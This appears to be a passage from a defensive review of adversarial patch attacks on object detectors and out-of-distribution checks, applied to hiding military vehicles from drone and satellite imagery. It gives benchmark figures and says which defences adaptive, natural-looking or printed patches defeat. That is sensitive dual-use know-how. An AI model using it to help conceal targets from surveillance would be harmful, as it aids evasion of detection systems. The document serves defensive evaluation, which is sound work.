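*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences that look for quite different signs of a patch.

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It calculates a gradient for each pixel:

*g* = √(Δ*a*² + Δ*b*²)

Here Δ*a* and Δ*b* are the changes in brightness to the next pixel across and the next pixel down. LGS then dampens regions with a high gradient. A row of bare soil with values of 100, 102, 101 and 103 changes by one or two per step, while a patch with values of 30, 220, 40 and 210 changes by 170 to 190. However, attackers often smooth their patches so that they survive printing and blur, and this smoothing also lowers the gradient.

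Jedi measures entropy, or how varied the pixel values in a window are:

*H* = −Σ *p*_i log₂ *p*_i

Here *p*_i is the share of pixels with value *i*. In a window of 16 pixels, *H* is 0 if all the values are the same, 1 if half the pixels have one value and half another, and 4 if all 16 differ. An autoencoder expands the high-entropy spots to cover the whole patch, and Jedi fills the area from the edge inwards with a weighted mix of the surrounding pixels. Tree canopy and rubble also have varied pixels, so the entropy threshold could be hard to set for overhead images.

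SAC and NAPGuard learn from examples of patches. SAC trains a segmentation network to label each pixel as patch or background. NAPGuard trains a detector to draw boxes around patches, including those that look like ordinary pictures. A related method, Ad-YOLO, adds a "patch" class to the existing person detector. How well all three methods work depends on how varied their training patches are.

PAD needs no training. It assumes that a patch has little to do with its surroundings and differs from them in image quality. According to *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending aerial detectors, PAD checks for the first property with mutual information, which measures how much one region helps to predict another, and for the second with compression quality. It can then use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects, to find the patch's exact edges.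 A tank parked in a wheat field also has little to do with its surroundings, so PAD could mistake the tank for a patch.

NutNet and DIFFender use generative models. NutNet splits the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder trained to reconstruct only clean images. If the autoencoder reconstructs a block poorly, NutNet treats the block as part of a patch and turns it grey. This applies the reconstruction-error test from the previous section to small areas, and an unfamiliar launcher could fail it as easily as a patch. DIFFender gives a diffusion model one text prompt to locate the patch and another to repaint it. Unlike whole-image purification, DIFFender repaints only the area it has marked.

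Zmask is the last of the nine defences that offer no proof. It finds features inside the network with unusually strong activation and masks the pixels that cause it.

### When covering the patch hides the vehicle

The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares three ways of covering a patch. The choice made little difference overall, though black worked better than grey and reconstructing the missing pixels had mixed results. The test images showed people at ground level, who are often large enough to recognise even with a black square on the chest.

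Targets in overhead images are smaller, and masking a patch can itself hide them. Researchers in Nanjing found that simply removing patches from tanks in satellite images caused a large drop in detection (*A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection*, 2022). *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) tested plain grey squares covering 20% of each vehicle's bounding box in drone images. On average across seven detectors, the grey squares hid 53% of the vehicles, compared with 84% for adversarial patches of the same size. A defence that found every patch and painted it grey could therefore still leave about half the vehicles hidden. For overhead images, a defence has to restore what was under the patch or use a detector that can recognise partly covered vehicles.

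### What the benchmark found

Zheng and colleagues made 94 patches by running 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors. They used eight of the methods against every detector and each of the other five against one or two. They applied each patch to 1,000 photographs of 416 by 416 pixels from two public collections, which gave 94,000 images. Most of the patches were meant to hide people from the detector. Their designers had full access to the detector but, in the main test, did not try to fool the defence.

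The main measure was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. AP rises as a detector finds more people and falls as it draws more false boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Without a defence, AP averaged 92.7 on clean images and 30.7 under hiding attacks.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Worst AP | AP on clean images | Seconds per image |
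|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | about 30 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.46 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12.2 |

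The LGS row is for a modified version. Smoothing alone could not remove modern patches, so Zheng and colleagues used LGS to locate the patches and then covered them, as the other defences do.

The best three defences recovered nearly three quarters of the AP lost to the patches. Their averages are almost equal, but NutNet was 15 points ahead of PAD in the "worst AP" column, which gives each defence's lowest result for any combination of attack and detector. An adversary who can test several patches will choose the one that works best, so a buyer should give this column more weight than the average.

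A defence can also make a detector less accurate. Patches fooled YOLOv7 least of the detectors tested, and its AP under attack was 65.1 with no defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender. On clean images, NutNet cut YOLOv7's AP from 95.6 to 87.2. Results for one detector are therefore weak evidence about another.

A loss on clean images matters more when attacks are rare. If AP could be averaged over clean and attacked images, NutNet would raise the average only when more than about 7% of images contained a patch. NAPGuard loses only 0.02 points on clean images, so it would be worth using even if attacks were very rare.

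Some of the defences are too slow for live video. Video at 30 frames per second leaves about 0.03 seconds to process each frame, and even SAC took 0.04 seconds on the researchers' hardware. A satellite image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels makes about 625 tiles of the size used in this test. At the same speeds, NutNet would process them in 44 seconds, NAPGuard in about five minutes and PAD in more than five hours.

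Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located patches. Zheng and colleagues found this misleading. NAPGuard was by far the most accurate, but NutNet, which was only average at locating patches, did more to stop attacks. A plausible reason is that covering part of a patch can be enough to break its effect. Larger patches were easier to find but left detectors with a lower AP even after the defence was applied. A military tester should therefore mainly measure how many vehicles the detector finds after masking, and treat the accuracy of the mask as secondary.

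The supplement also reports an appearing attack, in which a patch on an empty scene made detectors report a person. PAD and NutNet reduced the AP for these false people to zero on all six detectors tested, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1 or less. Such attacks are probably easier to stop because there is no real object under the patch to preserve. Ad-YOLO gave practically no protection because it also classified the patch as a person, and on five of the six detectors it did slightly worse than no defence.

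### Printed patches in front of a camera

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone, varying the light, viewing angle and distance (three to nine metres). They took 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is too few to test every combination of conditions on each patch. The patches became less effective with distance, with AP rising from 60 to 85 when no defence was used. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences performed worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles.

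Defences that had done well on digital images mostly did well here too, but many of the others overtook PAD. PAD found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and cover them.

For a drone looking straight down, a patch on a vehicle's roof is always seen head-on, which was the most difficult view in the phone test. Distance has the opposite effect, because a patch seen from high above fills few pixels. The test does not show which effect would be larger.

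### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Two of the attacks in the benchmark, GNAP and DM-NAP, produced pictures of dogs instead of abstract prints. Zheng and colleagues give the following AP values for these and three abstract patches:

| Patch | Appearance | No defence | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Abstract | 33.9 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | Abstract | 36.6 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
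| TC-EGA | Abstract | 44.4 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| DM-NAP | Dog | 71.2 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |
| GNAP | Dog | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |

NAPGuard added about 40 points against AdvPatch but fewer than three against DM-NAP, and SAC made almost no difference against either dog patch. Although the defences were clearly poor at finding the dog patches, the detector still did at least as well against them as against most of the abstract patterns, because the dog patches had done less damage to begin with. An ordinary attack can set a patch's pixels almost freely, but GNAP and DM-NAP are limited to natural-looking pictures that an image generator can produce, which leaves fewer ways to mislead the detector.

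Earlier researchers thought that natural-looking patches escaped detection because they had less fine grain. Zheng and colleagues measured the grain and found little difference. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. Among patches made to fool one of the detectors, the abstract AdvPatch and T-SEA patches were 61 apart, while each was 107 to 120 from the dog patches. A defence trained on abstract patches is therefore tuned to the wrong region of feature space for natural-looking ones. One set of TC-EGA patches supports this explanation, because it was abstract but had unusual features, and it also got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO.

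If unfamiliar patches are the problem, more varied training should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of their images and raised AP by an average of 15 points. The gain extended to two types of patch left out of training. On one of these, an adversarial "cloak", SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.3 to 22.4. Training NAPGuard on a smaller dataset, Apricot, which has 60 patches in about 1,000 images, lowered its score against the cloak from 52.2 to 43.9.

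A military developer would need a similar collection made from overhead images. It should include patterns that look natural from above, such as tarpaulins, vegetation or ordinary camouflage, because an adversary would most likely imitate these.

### Attackers who know about the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the patch to fool both the defence and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks got past many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and a smoother patch could defeat LGS. Jedi and Zmask held up better because lowering a patch's entropy or its effect on the network's features also weakens the attack. DIFFender benefited from the randomness of its diffusion model. PAD was hardly affected. This was mainly because SAM blocks the calculation that attackers normally use to improve a patch, but this does not necessarily make PAD safe.

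The benchmark tested SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet with adaptive attacks reused from the papers that introduced those defences. Researchers have little incentive to break their own defences, so stronger attacks may exist.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same defences against adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN, which is also in the benchmark. The table compares AP in the two tests.

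| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Benchmark, attacker unaware | *PBCAT* test, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| Ad-YOLO | 72.8 | 39.0 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark averages many attacks and uses the modified LGS, while the adaptive figures come from one type of patch and a different mix of images. Even so, the defences rank almost completely differently in the two. NAPGuard was the best of these five against an unaware attacker but added only ten points against an informed one, and LGS did worse than no defence. Jedi looked mediocre in the benchmark but hardly declined against an informed attacker. The two studies report different results for SAC, possibly because one used a stronger attack. PAD, NutNet and DIFFender were not in the second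 test, so PAD's apparent resistance is still supported by only one study.

Masking does not work against a pattern that covers the whole target. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial clothing on computer-generated people, and none of the ten defences without adversarial training exceeded an average precision (AP) of 6.0 against either kind. A defence that misses the clothing leaves the person hidden, and one that masks it also covers most of the person. Paint or netting over an entire vehicle would cause the same problem.

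Their own method, PBCAT, changes the detector instead of the image. During training, it adds patches to the areas of each object where the detector is most sensitive and makes faint changes to the whole image. The resulting detector scored 77.6 against the adaptive patch, and 60.2 and 56.4 against the two kinds of clothing. Its AP on clean images fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. A force could combine this with an input check if it can retrain its detector, which it often cannot do if it bought a finished model.

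### Defences with a proof

The only evidence for the defences described so far is that the attacks tried against them failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. ObjectSeeker, one of the two certified defences in the benchmark, obtains its proof by running the detector on partly covered copies of the image.

ObjectSeeker places lines across the image and, for each line, makes two copies of the image, one with each side blacked out. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, this makes 120 copies. The detector runs on each copy, and ObjectSeeker combines the boxes.

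Suppose a patch lies to the left of a vehicle, with a line between them. The copy that blacks out everything to the left of that line contains the vehicle but none of the patch. No pattern the attacker chooses can affect this copy, so the detector returns the same boxes for it as it would without an attack. If one of those boxes marks the vehicle, ObjectSeeker will report it.

A developer can check the vehicles in labelled test images against every patch position that the limits allow. For each position, at least one copy must exclude the whole patch and still produce a box on the vehicle. Only vehicles that pass at every position have a guarantee against hiding attacks. The developer can report what share of the test vehicles has this guarantee, but an analyst cannot tell whether a vehicle in a new image has it, because the check requires knowing where the vehicle is. The guarantee does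 not cover appearing attacks, because copies that still contain the patch can add false boxes.

The masks don't depend on the patch's size, but the proof has to assume one, because a larger patch leaves less of the vehicle visible. This is a serious limit for satellite images. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a car is about 15 by 6 pixels. If a one-metre patch lies in the middle of its roof, any copy that removes the patch leaves at most about six pixels of the car's length. Thirty lines across a 512-pixel tile are more than 16 pixels apart, so sometimes no line crosses the car in the right place, and every copy that removes the patch also removes the car. Probably few small vehicles would qualify for a guarantee.

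The number of patches is another limit, because two patches on opposite sides of a vehicle require two masks. There are 7,140 ways to pair 120 masks and 280,840 ways to choose three, so the benchmark describes the computation required as growing exponentially. It reports results for only one or two patches. With YOLOv3 as the detector and an attacker unaware of the defence, ObjectSeeker's AP was 69.2 with one patch and 68.9 with two. PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet all scored above 86 with one patch and at least 80 with two. A buyer who chooses ObjectSeeker therefore gives up considerable ordinary performance for a guarantee that covers some targets.

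### Defences built for drones and satellites

The Nanjing researchers worked on the images closest to military surveillance, 1,000 Google Earth satellite pictures containing tanks. The red, green and blue values usually change in the same place at a natural edge, such as the side of a road, but often change in different places in a printable patch. Their defence therefore subtracts the gradients of the colour channels from one another, which removes most natural edges and leaves the patch. The software then covers what remains and uses an image generator to reconstruct the area from its surroundings. The researchers also erased random rectangles from the tanks in the detector's training images, so that it learned to cope with imperfect repairs.

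With YOLOv3 as the detector, AP was 92.4 on clean images, 0.01 under attack and 91.5 with the defence. With YOLOv4, the figures were 98.1, 0.1 and 97.3. The defence was about equally effective when the patch lay beside the tank.

These are the best results of any patch defence for overhead images, but the test was easy in several ways. The researchers pasted the patches in digitally and used only three designs. They blurred some patches to make them harder to find, but did not optimise any against the defence. An attacker who knew the method could try to make the three colours change in the same places. The main results also give no AP for clean tiles processed by the defence, so they do not show how often it damages unattacked images.

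Pathak and colleagues treated the patch as an obstruction to remove. They covered parts of vehicles in drone images with ordinary textures and trained a small autoencoder to restore the vehicles, so training required no adversarial patches. The autoencoder reduced the share of vehicles hidden by such patches from 84% to 59% and added about 4% to processing time. This improvement is much smaller than in the tank study, but they tested the method on seven detectors and more varied images, and the software is light enough to run on a drone.

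The method's benefits may not extend to satellite tiles. Pathak and colleagues excluded objects that filled less than 0.1% of the image, equivalent to about 20 by 20 pixels in a 640 by 640 frame. A car seen at 0.3 metres per pixel covers less than a quarter of that area. The method also assumes that the patch is on the vehicle, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports attacks that work with the patch beside the target, supported by trials with scale models.

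*ARMOR* describes a method for users with fewer than 1,000 labelled images from their site. The method first trains the detector normally, then on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and the objects carry random patches. A final stage adds the original images back, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat anything that isn't black as an object. In use, the detector receives unaltered images and needs no separate check. Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on cars seen by a fixed camera above a street. Compared with other defences, it raised the detector's confidence under attack by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while confidence on clean images stayed above 0.90. Confidence is the detector's own estimate, so this gain cannot be compared with AP or converted into a number of extra cars found.

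*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) extends Ad-YOLO with an extra layer for detecting patches and trains it partly on drone images. The new version, Ad_YOLO+, lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks in a simulator.

| Defence | Images | Test with printed patches | Test with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing tank defence | Satellite | No | No, only blurred patches |
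| Pathak and colleagues | Drone | Toy cars at 1:50 scale | None reported |
| *ARMOR* | Fixed aerial camera | Yes | Yes |
| Ad_YOLO+ | Drone and ground-level | Simulated | Yes, in simulation |

The toy-car test was a proof of concept with about 100 images. *ARMOR* has the most complete set of tests, but it used camera images of civilian cars, which differ greatly from satellite images of military equipment.

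Another option is to compare sensors, because a pattern printed to fool a colour camera may not work on radar. Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, combined optical, infrared and radar detections and weighted each sensor according to the weather. The combined system passed the detection threshold in nine of ten simulated missions. The simulation drew each sensor's chance of detection at random from an assumed range and contained no images or patches, so it tested the weighting formula but not whether a patch that fools one sensor also fools the others.

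## Testing the checks against an attacker who knows them

Feature squeezing and several patch defences looked strong until researchers used knowledge of how they worked to attack them. A buyer needs results from this kind of adaptive attack before relying on any check.

### What an adaptive attack has to achieve

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer for an image *x*, *y* the correct answer, *S*(*x*) the OOD score and *τ* the alarm threshold. The attacker looks for an altered image *x*′ that meets both conditions at once:

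*f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* and *S*(*x*′) ≤ *τ*, with *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

*A*(*x*) is the set of images the attacker can produce from *x*. For a digital attack, it might contain every image whose colour values differ from the original's by at most 8/255. For a physical attack, it contains every picture the sensor could take after the attacker puts a printed panel in the scene. In a hiding attack, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* means the detector draws no box around the vehicle. If the system cleans images first, *f* stands for the cleaning and the model together.

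An invented example shows why both conditions belong in the same test. Each attack alters 100 tiles.

| Attack aimed at | Tiles the model gets wrong | Of these, flagged | Errors that reach the analyst unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| The model and the check | 60 | 6 | 54 |

The adaptive attack fools the model less often but is far more useful to the attacker. A tester who ran only the attack that targets the model alone would report that the check caught 94% of errors.

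Some attacks need to change only the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. If an image shows a class absent from training, the classifier already mislabels it, so the attacker only has to make it look familiar to the check. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) calls this an OOD→ID attack. An adversary could use it to get images of a new launcher past the check. In an ID→OOD attack, the attacker alters a familiar image until the check flags it, which could be used to swamp analysts with alarms or make the system reject images of a particular area.

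### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting attacked images and found ways to evade all ten. The main lesson was that a detector's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it will catch an attack designed to evade it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues cite the study in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), where they advise developers to test with strong attacks and note that attackers have often broken new defences quickly.

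The computer scientist Florian Tramèr later argued that this pattern is to be expected, because robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. He first assumes that a check works. This means that the model classifies an original image correctly and the check passes it, and that for every change of up to 8/255, either the check flags the altered image or the model still classifies it correctly.

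Someone could then build a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255 without ever rejecting an image. Given an attacked image, it would search all the images within 4/255 of it for one that the check accepts, then return the model's answer for that one. Such an image always exists, because the original is within 4/255 and the check accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 8/255 from the original, and within that distance the check accepts only images that the model classifies correctly, so the returned answer is correct.

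A check that worked this well on 90% of images would therefore imply that a classifier could be right on at least 90% of images under attacks half as strong. If nobody has built such a classifier, the check's result is more likely due to weak testing than to a breakthrough.

The argument doesn't account for computing time, and the search could take far too long to be practical. A check might therefore still be easier to build than an equally robust classifier that runs at a useful speed. The argument also depends on two small changes adding up to one permitted change. This is true of limits such as 8/255, but not necessarily of a single printed patch, since two patches in different places don't make one patch.

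The argument also assumes that the check uses only the image. It doesn't apply to a cryptographic signature, which uses a secret key the attacker doesn't have, and it may not apply to a second sensor, which can record something the attacker hasn't altered. It doesn't apply to new classes either, because the model has no correct answer for them.

### OOD scores that miss ordinary attacks

Many OOD scores fail to detect attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Lorenz and colleagues attacked image classifiers without trying to lower any OOD score, then tested whether 16 common scores detected the attacks. All 16 are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained model. They include maximum softmax probability, energy, nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance.

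None of the post-hoc detection methods that Lorenz and colleagues tested gave satisfactory results. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, only two methods, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, partly detected three of the four attacks. The researchers conclude that current post-hoc methods aren't ready for real-world use while they remain vulnerable to such well-known attacks.

One of the four attacks, similar to a digital patch, could change the pixels in a small region by any amount but left the rest of the image unchanged. On CIFAR-10, altering a region of 8 by 8 pixels, or 6% of the image, changed the classifier's answer for 68% of images. Of the four attacks, this one came closest to a realistic military attack, but it was still digital, and a patch covering 6% of a satellite tile would be huge.

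### OOD scores under direct attack

The results are much worse when the attacker targets the score itself. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of check twice, once normally and once with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 8/255.

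| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.830 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial | 0.756 | 0.378 |

An AUROC of zero means that the attack made every unfamiliar image score as more familiar than every familiar one. Adversarial training prevented this, but the AUROC was still below chance, and performance on unattacked images fell.

CIFAR-100 was the hardest of nine sets of unfamiliar images. With adversarial training, RODEO averaged 0.932 without an attack and 0.695 under attack. Its closest rival, a method called ATD, has a published average of 0.684 under attack, but that figure leaves out CIFAR-100. Including it lowers ATD's average to 0.649.

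These tests attacked the familiar and unfamiliar images at the same time. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who developed the HALO method, tested the two kinds of attack separately, also using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one.

| Method | No attack | Unfamiliar images attacked | Familiar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.906 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
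| ATOM | 0.914 | 0.498 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| ATD | 0.801 | 0.605 | 0.536 | 0.350 |
| HALO | 0.834 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.489 |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a set of unrelated images. It does well until an attacker alters the images, then fails completely. ATOM also trains on attacked versions of some of these unrelated images. This gives it some protection when the attacker alters unfamiliar images, but almost none when the attacker alters familiar ones. A buyer who saw only the first two columns could easily miss this weakness.

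The last column is too pessimistic for an adversary trying to conceal one launcher. That adversary has no reason to alter the thousands of harmless tiles that the check processes the same day, so the column for attacked unfamiliar images fits better. Someone with access to the whole feed could alter the harmless tiles too, but could also do something simpler, such as replacing the tile that shows the launcher.

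With both sets attacked, ATD scored 0.350 here and 0.371 in the tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, which suggests that the two studies were about equally demanding. HALO's 0.489 is therefore probably a real improvement on RODEO's 0.378, although the studies used different networks and attack settings. Neither method does better than chance when both sets are attacked.

### What adversarial training needs

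HALO trains a network on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It penalises the network when an attack changes its output, and a further term limits how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues show why both sets matter with an artificial two-dimensional problem that has a perfect solution. Training on attacked points from only one set, familiar or unfamiliar, protected only that set, and the network solved the whole problem only when it trained on both. A force that has made its classifier robust can't assume that the OOD score built on it is also robust.

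RODEO focuses on choosing the unfamiliar training images, which should be varied and close to the familiar ones. To see why closeness matters, suppose familiar images lie at 0 on a line and the unfamiliar training images at 4, so the network draws its boundary halfway between, at 2. If an attacker shifts a real unfamiliar image by 1, from 4 to 3, the check still catches it. If the training images had been at 10, the boundary would have been at 5, and the check would have missed the image at 4 even without an attack.

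RODEO obtains such images by adding noise to a familiar picture and having a diffusion model turn it into something related. A text prompt guides the change, for example from a screw to a nail or to a broken screw. Filters then remove results that still look like the original class.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared these generated images with ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar training set. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-10, the generated images and the photographs performed almost equally, with AUROCs under attack of 0.702 and 0.693. When the familiar images were head CT scans, the generated images gave 0.686 and the photographs 0.013. Infrared frames and satellite tiles also look very different from ordinary photographs, so a military developer would probably need to generate training images from the force's own imagery. The diffusion model would have to be able to depict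 related equipment from above.

RODEO had one of its worst results on MVTec AD, a set of industrial products in which the unfamiliar items are mostly damaged versions of familiar ones. Its AUROC was 0.615 without an attack and 0.149 under an attack limited to 2/255. This result is among the most relevant to new military equipment, because a launcher on a known truck chassis also differs from familiar vehicles in only part of the image.

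### Smoothing the score without retraining

A force that can't retrain its model can't use adversarial training. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, which needs only the existing model and out-of-distribution score. ROSS makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and scores them all. It then replaces the original score with the median, so a few extreme values have little effect.

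ROSS also measures how much the scores vary, on the theory that unfamiliar images have less stable scores. Suppose five copies of one tile score 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24, and five copies of another score 0.05, 0.10, 0.22, 0.45 and 0.70. Both medians are 0.22, but the typical distance from the median is 0.01 for the first tile and 0.17 for the second, so ROSS treats the first tile as more familiar. It counts stability as a sign of familiarity only if the median already looks familiar, because some very unfamiliar images also have stable scores.

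The table gives average AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against six unfamiliar image sets when the attacker alters only the unfamiliar images. The fDBD score estimates how close an image is to the boundaries between known classes.

| Largest change per colour value | Softmax | Softmax with ROSS | fDBD | fDBD with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |
| 2/255 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
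| 4/255 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

ROSS helps considerably against weaker attacks, but at 8/255 it mostly turns a reversed ranking into a random one. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax with ROSS also accepted 90% of the unfamiliar images attacked at this strength. More noise doesn't solve the problem. With a third score, GEN, raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered the AUROC on unattacked images from 0.85 to 0.59, and the result under the strongest attack also fell slightly.

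Even these figures may be too favourable, because the main tests attacked the original score and not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues report one adaptive test, at 4/255 with five noisy copies, in which the attack was about three AUROC points less effective than the ordinary one. They take this as evidence that the ordinary attack was strong enough. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. The adaptive attack may have done worse only because it was poorly optimised.

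Retraining gives more protection where it is possible. Averaged over the same six unfamiliar sets, again with only the unfamiliar images attacked at 8/255, HALO scored 0.80 and the best ROSS version scored 0.59. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a lightweight first line of defence and accept that adversarially trained methods may be better against stronger attacks.

### How much carries over to a physical scene

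All these attacks altered image files, so they are direct evidence only about an adversary who can alter images between the sensor and the model. Signing every image from the sensor onwards would block most such attacks. An adversary who can alter only the scene can't add a faint, exact change to every pixel, and is also limited by printing, distance, light and viewing angle.

A physical attacker also has the advantage of not being bound by the 8/255 limit, because a printed pattern can change the pixels it covers by as much as the ink allows. The AUROCs above are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds for physical attacks. They do show that the scores have no built-in resistance to attack, so any protection in the field would have to come from the practical difficulty of carrying one out.

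An adversary may not need an optimised pattern to lower an OOD score. A canvas cover that makes a launcher look like an ordinary truck would also lower the score, and would fool many analysts. A test should include simple disguises like this, which cost less than a printed pattern and need no knowledge of the model.

### Trials with overhead cameras

The best evidence on physical attacks against overhead imagery concerns detectors without an input check. Den Hollander and others made an early proposal to lay patches over large military assets that are hard to hide under ordinary camouflage nets, but they tested it only digitally, by adding patches to existing images. Du and others (2022) put printed patches on and near real cars.

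In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared digital and printed patches against YOLOv3, an older but widely studied detector. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. In the digital test, average precision for cars fell from 56 without a patch to 6 with a patch on the roof and 7 with strips around the car.

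Much of this drop didn't depend on optimisation. A random pattern on the roof lowered average precision to 20, and random strips lowered it to 27. The optimised patches clearly lowered it further, but without random patterns for comparison, readers would have attributed the entire loss to the adversarial design.

The physical images were taken from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. They showed three cars, some moving, in sun and shade. The researchers divided the detector's average confidence with a patch by its average confidence without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. In the street scene, the ratio was 0.20 to 0.34 for roof patches but 0.43 and 0.75 for strips. The strips had reduced confidence most in the digital test, so digital results did not predict which kind of patch would work better outdoors.

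Results also varied with conditions. In the car park, the ratios for roof patches included 0.21 in shade and 0.75 in direct sun. If the detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.90 and the system shows boxes above 0.50, a ratio of 0.21 would lower the confidence to about 0.19 and hide the car, while a ratio of 0.75 would lower it to about 0.68 and leave the car visible. We can't tell from the ratio alone how many cars the patches hid.

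These results may not come from a new trial. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to another work, and the set-up closely resembles the one used by Du and others. A reader should count the two sets of results as one body of evidence unless someone confirms that the images differ.

Neither result would transfer easily to satellites. The roof patch covered one square metre, or about 11 pixels at a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres. The strips were 20 centimetres wide, which is narrower than one pixel. An adversary could use much larger patterns on a ship, an aircraft or a building, so the proposal for large military assets deserves a proper physical test.

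None of these overhead trials included an input check. Of the defences for aerial images described earlier, only *ARMOR* was tested against both printed patches and adaptive attacks, and it adds no input check. None of this work includes the test a defence buyer needs to see, in which a pattern designed to defeat both the detector and an input check is printed and then photographed from above.

### Stating what the attacker knows and can reach

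A useful test begins with a written description of what the attacker knows and what they can alter. These are separate, since someone may understand a check perfectly and still be able to alter only the scene being photographed.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses a published pattern | None of this system | The scene |
| Has read about the system | The type of model and check | The scene |
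| Has captured or bought a copy | Can run the model and check at will | The scene |
| Has entered the network | Everything, including the threshold | The image file |
| Has supplied training or reference images | Some or all of the system | The reference set |

A tester should run at least one attack with full knowledge of the checks, even if such an attacker seems unlikely. This gives a worst case for the chosen kind of access, and the checks may not stay secret. A drone that crashes behind enemy lines could give the adversary a working copy of its software. Tests that assume less knowledge can then show how much protection secrecy adds while it lasts.

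The description should also set physical limits, such as the largest panel that fits on a vehicle, how many the attacker may use and how long the panels must stay in place. Hiding a vehicle during one satellite pass is easier than hiding it from a drone that circles for an hour.

### Attacking the whole system

A test attack has to go through every step a real image would, including compression, tiling, cleaning, scoring, detection and any rule that combines several frames. Testing the steps separately can give the wrong answer. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that both checks miss.

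Tiling needs its own test because an attacker usually can't control where the tile edges fall. A patch that works in the middle of a tile may fail when an edge cuts through it. Overlapping tiles give the detector another chance to find the target, provided the software doesn't discard the successful detection when it merges the results. For video, the tester should measure the attack's success over each complete pass as well as in each frame. A vehicle hidden in 80% of frames may still be obvious to an analyst, or may never appear long enough to trigger a rule that requires five detections in a row.

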